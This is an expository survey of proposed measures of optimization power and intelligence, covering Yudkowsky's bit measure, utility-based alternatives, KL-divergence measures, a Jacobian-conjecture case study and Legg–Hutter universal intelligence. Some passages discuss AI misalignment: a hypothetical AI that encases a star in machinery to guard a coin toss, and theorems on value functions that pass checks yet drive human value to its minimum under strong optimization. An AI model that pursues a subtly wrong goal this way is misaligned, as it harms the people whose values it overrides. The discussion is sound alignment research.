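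To forget the friend selectively, he must already know which part of the world the friend is. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector". If so, we could use the measure to check an agent we had already found, but not to find one. This matters if we want to search a neural network for an optimizer that nobody put there on purpose.

One reader replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, we imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Sometimes we don't need to forget anything. If we climb a hill expecting forest and find a grid of suburban houses, we can use our actual expectations as the baseline because we hadn't thought of the builders. Altair suggested instead comparing what the system did with the average over all possible trajectories. That average includes the optimizer's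 own trajectory, but the others far outweigh it. Demski agreed that the forgetting works in many cases but remained skeptical that mathematics could capture it in general.

His own proposal, *endorsement*, uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and then Bob looks at it. If Alice learned that Bob now gives heads a probability of *p*, she would give it the same probability:

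P_Alice(heads | Bob's probability of heads is *p*) = *p*

Alice then endorses Bob's beliefs about the coin. The same idea extends to decisions. Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing a certain goal if learning his choice would lead her to make the same one when pursuing that goal. The passenger sees his friend this way because if he were driving and knew which turn his friend would take, he would take it too.

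Endorsement is a yes-or-no test, unlike Yudkowsky's numerical measure. Demski hoped to recover degrees by comparing agents. If Alice still follows Carol after learning what Bob chose, but stops following Bob after learning what Carol chose, she trusts Carol more. A reader found that such comparisons don't always produce a consistent ranking. Altair raised a more basic objection: children are clearly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals, and that we can detect weaker agents by judging them from the viewpoint of an observer with less knowledge or computing power. Choosing that observer means choosing a baseline again, though a less artificial one.

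### Power and effort

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that pressing a button that produces the best possible world takes the same effort as pressing one beside it that produces a taco, yet seems to show vastly more optimization power. It does if we compare the results with all possible states of the world, but most of that gap arises because this baseline leaves out the buttons. If the baseline is instead someone who presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0.

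The same reader felt uneasy about crediting great power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. A sensible baseline handles this too, because most people who own a television would watch it anyway. Her other cases are harder to handle. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and difficult in a desert, so she called finding the right baseline the entire problem.

A system can also work very hard and still score low. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked. It scores only about 1 bit, because the coin had about a 50% chance of not landing heads anyway. More effort can't raise a system's score above that of the best available outcome.

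Another commenter compared two tasks of writing 10 million binary digits. In one, no two neighboring digits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the other, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but almost anyone would say composing the song takes more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. A mind that couldn't see the pattern, and could only try sequences and learn whether they passed, would find it harder than the song.

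He calls what people judge in such cases *impressiveness*, and thinks we should derive it from optimization power instead of starting with it. To Deep Blue's programmers, its victories come from one programming job, but the machine has to search for good moves again in every game. A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly distinguished power, which we can observe without knowing how a mind works, from effort, which depends on the method of search. This is a reasonable defense of the measure, but it means we can't determine which of two equally successful systems was more efficient without also measuring the effort each put into its search.

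### When bits are evidence

A reader raised a statistical objection to Yudkowsky's claim that a high score is evidence for an optimizer. The score uses a *tail probability*, the chance of doing at least this well without an optimizer, whereas evidence depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probability of exactly this outcome with and without an optimizer. The reader compared this to a familiar mistake in interpreting p-values. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

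The eight equally likely outcomes are a smaller example of this. Suppose an optimizer achieves the best outcome 90% of the time and the second best 5% of the time. The second best outcome scores 2 bits. But it has probability 0.05 with the optimizer and 0.125 without it, so seeing it multiplies the odds that the optimizer is present by 0.05/0.125 = 0.4. Seeing the best outcome multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.125 = 7.2.

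The objector granted that the score works as evidence of an optimizer if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Each extra bit then doubles the likelihood ratio, because the outcome becomes half as likely by chance and no less likely with an optimizer. This is a strong assumption, but it may be a tolerable approximation when we know little about a suspected optimizer. The objection does not apply to using bits to measure how much a known optimizer has achieved.

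### Wealth, bodies and solved games

A reader asked what separates optimization power from wealth, since rich people also achieve unlikely goals. Another reader gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. In the reverse case, a brilliant AI stored on a disk with no connection to the outside world scores zero because it can't steer anything.

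Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes efficiency and a range of domains, not just bits in a single domain. One of his readers saw wealth as a way to outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying for the work of clever engineers. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed looking at what stays the same when the agent moves to a new environment. Intelligence goes with the agent and wealth usually doesn't, although the boundary blurs if, for example, the agent's intelligence depends on a drug.

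We can also adjust the baseline by comparing an agent with one that has the same body and bank balance but chooses its actions at random. This doesn't penalize a paralyzed person for being unable to raise an arm or a prisoner for being locked up, because the random agent has the same limits. Critics of this approach noticed that it treats paralysis from nerve damage differently from paralysis from brain damage. The village idiot also still gets a huge score for one lucky piece of knowledge, because someone hitting keys at random would almost never enter the right password.

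Yudkowsky counts a checkers program as an optimizer even when its success is guaranteed. By 2008 a program could play provably correct checkers from the standard opening position. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* had argued that finding the highest peak in a mountain range takes more power than climbing a single hill, even if chance is equally likely to reach either summit. Yudkowsky replied that this measures the effort of searching, and that by such reasoning checkers now requires no optimization power, because a program can play it as automatically as water runs downhill. Some readers took this for his own view and objected that a problem doesn't stop being an optimization problem when someone solves it. He then explained that he considers the program the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers from that position. His formula supports this because it uses a player making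 random moves as the baseline, so the program gets the same score for a given result whether or not anyone can prove that its moves are correct.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 shows how much the score can vary for a single achievement. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates back to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939 (Fortune, 2026), concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so no two points end up in the same place.

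Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, from Monash Lens. The counterexample is a map made up of three polynomials in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

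Checking the map is quick, but the mathematician Terence Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find it. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. About 1,300 of its coefficients must be zero for it to be constant, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

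To turn this into bits, we need a baseline. One option is to pick all 360 coefficients of the three polynomials at random from the whole numbers between −12 and 12, a range that includes every coefficient in the actual map. A more informed baseline picks random coefficients for only the 16 terms that appear in the map. This is a natural choice because Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that simple properties explain which terms appear but not which coefficients they have.

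Tao's geometric explanation suggests a third baseline. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. With a suitable choice of scale, we can still recover the original pair if we already know roughly what it was. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample must be. The only remaining step is to cut the construction down to three dimensions. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of cut, and exactly one gives a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

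| Baseline | What is left to chance | Score of the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Any polynomials of degree up to seven | 360 coefficients | at most 1,672 bits |
| Polynomials with the right terms | 16 coefficients | at most 74 bits |
| Tao's construction | one of three kinds of cut | 1.6 bits |

The first two scores are upper limits because any other counterexample in the same range would count as equally good, and nobody knows how many there are. The third assumes that each kind of cut is equally likely.

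The large scores are meaningful, because if this map turned up in a list of supposedly random polynomials, we would be right to suspect that someone had looked for it. They also fit Tao's view that blind search would probably have failed. The small score applies to someone who already has the construction, which Tao worked out after seeing the answer.

These numbers don't measure how much of the achievement belongs to Fable. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. To isolate the model's share, we would need to know how likely Alpöge and Mathew were to find a counterexample without it. The score also doesn't depend on how long the search took or whether anyone cared about the conjecture.

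## Measures that use utilities, and the limits on any such measure

Yudkowsky's score uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can give a higher score to an action the agent would reject. *Optimisation Measures*, the August 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely under the baseline. One action leads to the middle outcome for certain. Another has an equal chance of leading to the worst outcome or the best.

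The sure thing has an expected utility of 3. The gamble's is 2, which is less than the baseline's 2.33, so the agent would do better by doing nothing than by gambling. But the sure thing's middle outcome scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the step from middle to best counts for more than the step from worst to middle, although the agent values it only a third as much. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues more generally that once we turn an ordering into bits to compare uncertain results, we are back to maximizing a numerical reward. An ordering doesn't let us average results over time either. We can pick out the best, worst or median moment of a trajectory, but we can't say how good the trajectory was overall.

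Measuring optimization power in bits can also exaggerate how worrying an AI is. *How to measure optimisation power*, an early post on the subject, describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but which isn't frightening because its solution is only slightly better.

An action can be scored by how likely the baseline is to do at least as well as the action's expected utility, but this can give a helpful action and a harmful one the same score. If the baseline utilities follow a bell curve and the action is one standard deviation above average, the probability is about 16%, which gives a score of 2.7 bits. In the three-outcome example, the baseline has a 2/3 chance of reaching a utility of at least 3 and the same chance of reaching at least 2. Actions with expected utilities of 3 and 2 therefore both score 0.58 bits, though the first is an improvement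 and the second does harm.

### Relative growth in expected utility

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, had already noticed that Yudkowsky's score doesn't reflect the stakes, since an optimizer gets the same credit no matter how good the outcomes it missed were.

He wanted a measure of power at each moment that would be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted constant power to produce exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and get better and better returns. Dividing the rate of change of expected utility by expected utility itself gives a growth rate, which meets the second requirement. But if expected utility is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel and the score is positive. Altair therefore tentatively divided by the absolute value:

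OP = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

For a single action, we can replace the rate of change with the difference from the baseline. The sure thing then scores (3 − 2.33)/2.33 = 0.29 and the gamble scores −0.14, so they are in the right order. But adding 10 to every utility lowers the first score to 0.05, and subtracting 2.33 from every utility makes it infinite, though neither change affects the preferences. Dividing by the baseline treats the zero point of the utility scale as meaningful when it is arbitrary, which is the same mistake as calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C.

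Altair argued in defense that utility might have a true zero, because an optimizer with no resources can't do anything. Expected utility near zero would then mean that the optimizer is about to lose its last chance to act. That may suit a system that values resources for their own sake, but many other goals can be met without resources. For example, an agent that wants a certain coin to land tails can get what it wants while owning nothing.

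His readers preferred simpler answers. One preferred the plain rate of change and thought exponential growth should require growing power. Another suggested subtracting the options' average expected utility from that of the chosen option, then dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the options' expected utilities are spread. If the options are the three sure outcomes, the standard deviation is 1.70, so choosing the middle one scores 0.67/1.70 = 0.39. Adding a constant to all the utilities or doubling them does not change this score.

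### Utilities as code lengths

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) connects utilities directly with bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that are likely under some model and long ones to outcomes that are unlikely, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. Suppose we base a code on a model in which the world probably contains a finished house. A pile of lumber then takes many bits to describe, and building the house shortens the description.

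To get such a code from a utility function, we give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the powers are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, so the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. The code lengths are minus the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, or 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The sure thing takes 1.64 bits to describe and the gamble takes 2.64 on average. This 1-bit difference equals the difference between their expected utilities.

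This exact match is a problem because doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 raises the difference to 2 bits, though no preference has changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is correct but doesn't provide a measure of optimization, because one extra bit is just one extra unit of utility. The equivalence is still useful for other purposes, such as describing what a maximizer of expected utility does. The average code length is the sum of the randomness of the results and their distance from the model, so we can describe any such maximizer as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model.

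One reader objected to the equation in the title. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Specifying a liked state takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, which is 0.42 bits fewer however strongly the person feels. This difference is Yudkowsky's score for reaching a liked state. In Wentworth's code, a liked state is 1 bit shorter than a hated one if the utilities are 1 and 0, and 50 bits shorter if they are 50 and 0. So Wentworth's bits don't measure how small a target the optimizer hit, and the objection is right that the two counts can differ.

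Another reader asked how a utility with no upper limit could correspond to a code length, which can't go below zero. The reply was that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone makes them, so there are more bits to save. If the number of paperclips has no limit, every description may become infinitely long, but the differences between their lengths stay finite.

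### Shares of the baseline's utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also proposed a version of Yudkowsky's formula that uses utilities. It replaces the baseline's probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes. Utilities are measured from the worst outcome, so that shifting or rescaling them has no effect.

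In the example, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the baseline's expected utility, so reaching it scores log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together contribute all of it, so the middle outcome scores 0 bits. The gamble averages 0.40 bits and again beats the sure thing. The second best of three outcomes always scores 0 on this measure, because the worst outcome contributes nothing by definition. The measure therefore fails to do what it was meant to do, which was to give the second best of three a higher score when it is almost as good as the best.

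Its other defect is that it depends on outcomes that can't happen, even though they have no bearing on what the system did. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero under both the baseline and the action. Measured from this new minimum, the original utilities become 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, which are nearly equal. The score of the best outcome rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits, and the score of the middle one from 0 to 0.58. These are the scores that Yudkowsky's measure gives, so adding an impossible outcome has removed the information about utilities that the new measure was supposed to add. *Optimisation Measures* describes the effect as driving the score arbitrarily low, but the formula doesn't do that.

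### Six conditions that leave only expected utility

After these failures, *Optimisation Measures* listed the properties that a good measure should have and worked out which formulas have them. There are six formal conditions:

1. Small changes to the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
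3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. If the agent picks between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by how likely each is.

An informal seventh condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to get from utilities alone, and it shouldn't be brittle like the previous measure.

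Yudkowsky's score meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. It fails the first because, if the worst of the three utilities rises gradually from 0 to 3, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits until the two outcomes are tied, then drops suddenly to 0.

The six conditions together determine the formula almost completely, and the proof is short. By the sixth condition, an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so we only need a number *s*(*x*) for reaching each outcome *x* with certainty. By the fifth, averaging *s* must rank every gamble in the same order as averaging the utility *u*. Two functions that agree about all gambles can differ only in their zero point and their units, just as the traveller's choices between lotteries fixed where Bangkok lay between Amsterdam and Cardiff. So *s*(*x*) = *a* × *u*(*x*) + *b* for some positive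 *a*. The fourth condition fixes *b*, because the baseline itself must score zero. This leaves

OP = *a* × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline)

The factor *a* can depend on the baseline and the preferences but not on the action. The second condition requires it to cancel the units, so if we double the utilities, *a* must halve. The result makes sense only if we exclude the agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If we include it, the conditions contradict each other, because we can shrink any utility function towards total indifference without changing the scores, and continuity would then force all the scores to zero.

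For a single agent with a fixed baseline, any measure that meets the six conditions ranks the agent's actions by expected utility. It also gives the same answer as expected utility for how many times better one action is than another, so we may as well use expected utility.

The result doesn't give us a way to choose *a*, which we need in order to compare a thermostat with a chess engine. *Optimisation Measures* gives examples that divide by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, and says a subtler choice might be interesting. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Altair's reader suggested, is one such choice if we calculate it from the baseline distribution. Impossible outcomes don't affect it, which avoids one problem. But if the baseline makes one outcome nearly certain, the standard deviation is close to zero and even small improvements get huge scores. Nobody has shown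 whether some choice of *a* avoids all such problems.

The other option is to drop one of the conditions. A reader questioned the fourth and fifth with the example of someone who wants to maximize income and could either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under the fifth condition, though the robbery is surely harder. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, not for difficult acts that gain the agent little. Both positions are reasonable, and they suggest that "optimization power" refers to two things, difficulty and benefit, and that a single number can't always capture both.

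### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives up the sixth condition instead. It uses an action's disturbance, which is how far the action moves the probabilities from the baseline, regardless of any goal. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action does. Any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't raise the score.

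For the disturbance, *Optimisation Measures* uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. This is the average number of extra bits we need to describe outcomes drawn from one distribution, *p*, with a code designed for another, *q*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum over outcomes of *p*(*x*) × log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

In Garrabrant's measure, *p* is the baseline and *q* is the alternative distribution. Suppose the only outcomes are success and failure, and an action raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. The smallest sufficient change is to raise it to exactly 3/4, so the score is

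1/4 × log₂(1/3) + 3/4 × log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits

With three outcomes, an action can change the baseline more than its expected utility requires. The smallest change that matches the sure thing's expected utility of 3 gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. That change measures 0.14 bits, so the sure thing scores 0.14, although making the middle outcome certain changes the baseline far more. The gamble leaves the agent worse off than the baseline, so its score is the change needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility, with a minus sign, which is −0.02 bits. The two actions are finally in the right order, and their scores are in bits and don't depend on the units of utility.

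The drawback is that scores no longer average. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the action that raises the chance of success to 3/4 or to do nothing. Its overall chance of success is 1/2, which scores 0.19 bits, not half of 0.79. So we can score a plan, but we can't assign a number of bits to a single success. The scores of successive steps don't add up either. Going from 1/4 to 1/2 scores 0.19 bits and going from 1/2 to 3/4 scores 0.21, for a total of 0.40, but going from 1/4 to 3/4 in one step scores 0.79. *Optimisation Measures* recommends studying sequences next, because Claude Shannon's measure of information, the model for this search for a measure, does add up over independent events.

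A more serious problem appears when success becomes certain, because the KL divergence is infinite if *q* rules out something that can happen under *p*. The table shows how the divergence changes as an action raises the chance of success from 1/4, along with the divergence in the opposite direction, D(*q* ‖ *p*).

| Chance of success | Garrabrant's measure, in bits | Opposite direction, in bits |
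|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 3/4 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 9/10 | 1.72 | 1.37 |
| 99/100 | 4.18 | 1.90 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |

Under Garrabrant's measure, a device that raises the chance of the best outcome from 99% to 100% scores infinitely many bits, while a system that raises it from one in a million to 99% scores 6.6. This is hard to accept. Measuring in the opposite direction gives the device 0.01 bits and the system 19.7, which seems much more sensible. It also gives certain success 2 bits, as Yudkowsky's scale does.

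*Optimisation Measures* calls Garrabrant's proposal "not obviously weird", but the proposal is also sensitive to impossible outcomes. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose an action raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4, which scores 0.79 bits. Now add a prize worth 1,000 that never occurs under the baseline. Giving this prize a probability of 1 in 2,000 raises expected utility by as much as the action does, but disturbs the baseline by less than 0.001 bits, so the action's score falls below 0.001 bits. Measuring the disturbance in the opposite direction solves this when the prize is truly impossible, because any chance of reaching it then counts as an infinite disturbance. It doesn't help when the prize is merely very unlikely, since the score still falls below 0.01 bits if the prize has a baseline probability of one in a billion.

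*Optimisation Measures* acknowledges that the search for a measure of optimization may be misguided. Shannon's measure was valuable because probabilities don't directly measure information, whereas utilities already measure what an optimizer is trying to increase. The paper also suggests that the right definition may not involve utilities, or that we should start from a specific use for the measure instead of an analogy with information theory.

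### Power as a dial

One such use is to study what happens to human interests as an AI system gets better at pursuing a slightly wrong goal. We don't need to measure the power of any actual system for this. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, instead define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution and a power *k*, and returns a new distribution over states of the world. Each value of *k* from zero upwards gives one distribution, and the whole family must meet four conditions:

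1. At zero power, the distribution is the starting one.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as power increases.
3. As power grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any level below the highest possible value approaches 1.
4. The expected value of the target approaches the highest possible value.

The third and fourth conditions differ only when values are unbounded. An optimizer could then raise the expected value forever by pursuing ever larger values with ever smaller probability, while almost always producing something worthless. This would satisfy the fourth condition but not the third. Cross and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent for bounded values, and their results cover only that case.

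The main example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(*k* × value), where *k* is the optimizer's power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With the three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 and equal starting probabilities, a power of 1 makes their probabilities about 1%, 27% and 72%. This family is closely related to least disturbance because, among all distributions with a given expected value, it picks the one closest to the baseline, with closeness measured in the opposite direction from Garrabrant's.

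The definition doesn't solve the problem of units. Doubling all the values has the same effect on a Boltzmann optimizer as doubling *k*. Another optimizer that meets the conditions goes straight to the best state at any power above zero, so it performs the same at a power of 0.001 as at 1,000. We can say that one power setting is higher than another for the same optimizer, but not that two different optimizers are equally powerful.

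This is enough for the theorems, because they concern what happens as *k* goes to infinity. Cross and colleagues suppose that researchers deploy an AI after checking that its value function is close to the human one. They call the AI's value function *catastrophic* if every optimizer that pursues it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level from every starting distribution that leaves all states possible.

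In a finite world where humans consider no state perfect, one error is enough to make an AI's value function catastrophic. Suppose two trains approach a junction with two switches, and the AI chooses how to set them. Humans value the four possible results at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1. A Boltzmann optimizer that uses the AI's values and starts from equal probabilities lowers expected human value from 0.5 at zero power to 0.26 at a power of 10 and 0.006 at a power of 50. If humans consider some states perfect, a catastrophic value function must misjudge all of them and the worst state, because otherwise some optimizer could settle on a perfect state. With 9 perfect states out of 100, that requires at least 10 errors.

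The problem is worse in continuous worlds, where some value function passes the check and is still catastrophic, however small the permitted disagreement and however rarely the AI may exceed it. The proof constructs such a function by adding a spike to the human function at its lowest point, so thin that random testing would almost never land on it. A third result covers an AI that cares about everything humans care about but trades these things off differently. For example, a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. Serious harm is possible in this setting exactly when humans would dislike some of the states where nothing they care about can improve without something else they care about getting worse.

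These theorems prove only that bad value functions can pass the checks. To estimate the risk, we would also need to know how likely training is to produce each function. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is unnatural and expect most natural functions that pass a strict check to be fairly safe. They suggest limiting the pressure, for instance with a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the best few percent of actions instead of taking the very best. Whatever its values are, a quantilizer that draws from the best 1% of baseline actions is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits from the baseline, measured in the opposite direction from Garrabrant's. It can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline.

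## Intelligence as success across many tasks with limited resources

All the measures so far score a system on one goal in one setting, and a dumb system can score very well on them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After a dozen notes, any sensible player says yes every time. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player too dumb to notice the pattern might say no and survive, which makes him more successful than the sensible player but not more intelligent.

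Repeating the test averages out this kind of luck, but it doesn't correct for narrowness. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by skill. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

### What "efficient" and "cross-domain" add

Yudkowsky proposed a definition of intelligence in October 2008, in an essay whose title gives the definition: *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*.

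"Optimization" requires that the system steer. A large asteroid could do more damage than any tiger, but if we push it off course, it won't push itself back. A tiger follows when its prey dodges, and waits below when its prey climbs a tree.

The "cross-domain" requirement excludes the tiger, which cannot defend itself against poisoned meat. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could examine hundreds of millions of positions per second, but Kasparov could have stopped it by kicking the computer off the table, a move it could not model. One reader objected that humans also fall for equivalents of poisoned meat, citing the opaque mortgage securities of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that this is more like trying to outrun the tiger. The victims of a bad security understand the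 kind of game they are in and can fight back if they think of it, whereas the tiger does not know that meat can be a weapon.

No system can work in every possible domain. Most possible universes are featureless heat baths with nothing to learn, so Yudkowsky describes the domain of human intelligence as fairly simple processes in orderly universes.

The word "efficient" is mainly meant to exclude natural selection, which built both the bee and the beaver but has to run each experiment with real organisms, whereas a graduate student can rule out most designs by thinking in general terms. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later summary of the essay, also mentions dividing by the optimization used to make the system, which would credit much of Deep Blue's success to its programmers.

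Yudkowsky's definition combines two earlier ones, which his follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes. Legg and Hutter's concerns achieving goals in many environments, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's concerns making the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter gave a formula for the range of domains, but Yudkowsky did not.

### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's version of the cycle between agent and environment, each response of the environment includes a reward. The agent's performance in the environment is its expected total reward, and no environment may pay out more than 1 in total. The agent's *universal intelligence* is a weighted sum of its performance in all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate:

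Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10 because its rule is simpler than alternatives such as 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth.

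A complex environment can be easy. For example, an environment with a rich, unpredictable structure could give the full reward whatever the agent does. It would get a low weight because it is complex, even though every agent would succeed in it.

Two of Legg and Hutter's games, together with chess, are enough for a toy calculation. In the alternation game, the player chooses "up" or "down" each round and earns 1/2^*k* in round *k* if the choice differs from the previous one. Perfect alternation earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., or 1/2 in total. In the slide game, a player at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns 1/2^(*k*+4) in round *k*, or climb, which earns nothing. After a climb, the player slides down in the next round and earns 1/2^*k* for that round. Always resting earns 1/16 in total and climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3, but a player who looks only at the next reward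 will never climb. In chess, a win earns 1.

Suppose the three environments have complexities of 3, 4 and 10 bits. The chess engine repeats the same action in any game except chess, and in the slide game that action is resting. The other two players can't play chess.

| Environment | Weight | Chess engine | Short-sighted learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
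| Slide | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.083 |

The planner's score is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/16 = 0.083. Learning to win at chess would add only 0.001. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and say that a simple program that keeps statistics on which actions lead to reward is more intelligent than Deep Blue.

The table assumes that the learner and the planner find their strategies immediately. Since the rewards halve every round, a player who earned nothing in the first ten rounds of the alternation game would miss 99.8% of the available reward. An agent therefore has to rely heavily on the assumptions it starts with.

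Nobody can compute the full sum, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter regard their formula as a definition, not a test. A practical test would try the agent on a large sample of environments and use a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weighting. Critics have also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they don't use. They are correct, but this means that the ranking of agents depends on the weights, which in turn depend on a choice that the formula doesn't show.

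### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, a universal computer that can run any program. Switching to another universal computer raises any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. This number is the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, and they expect it to be small for reasonable machines.

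Each extra bit in a task's description halves the task's weight, so a few bits matter here, though they hardly matter when we compress a long file. Suppose the new machine has chess as a built-in command, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, alternation takes 12 and the slide takes 13. The chess engine then scores 0.50 and the planner scores 0.0002.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the real measure is just as easy to manipulate. Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence when the measure uses the same reference machine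 as AIXI.

We can make AIXI look stupid by constructing an environment where the first action it would choose leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. We then choose a machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same method works against any agent whose first action we know. Conversely, Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

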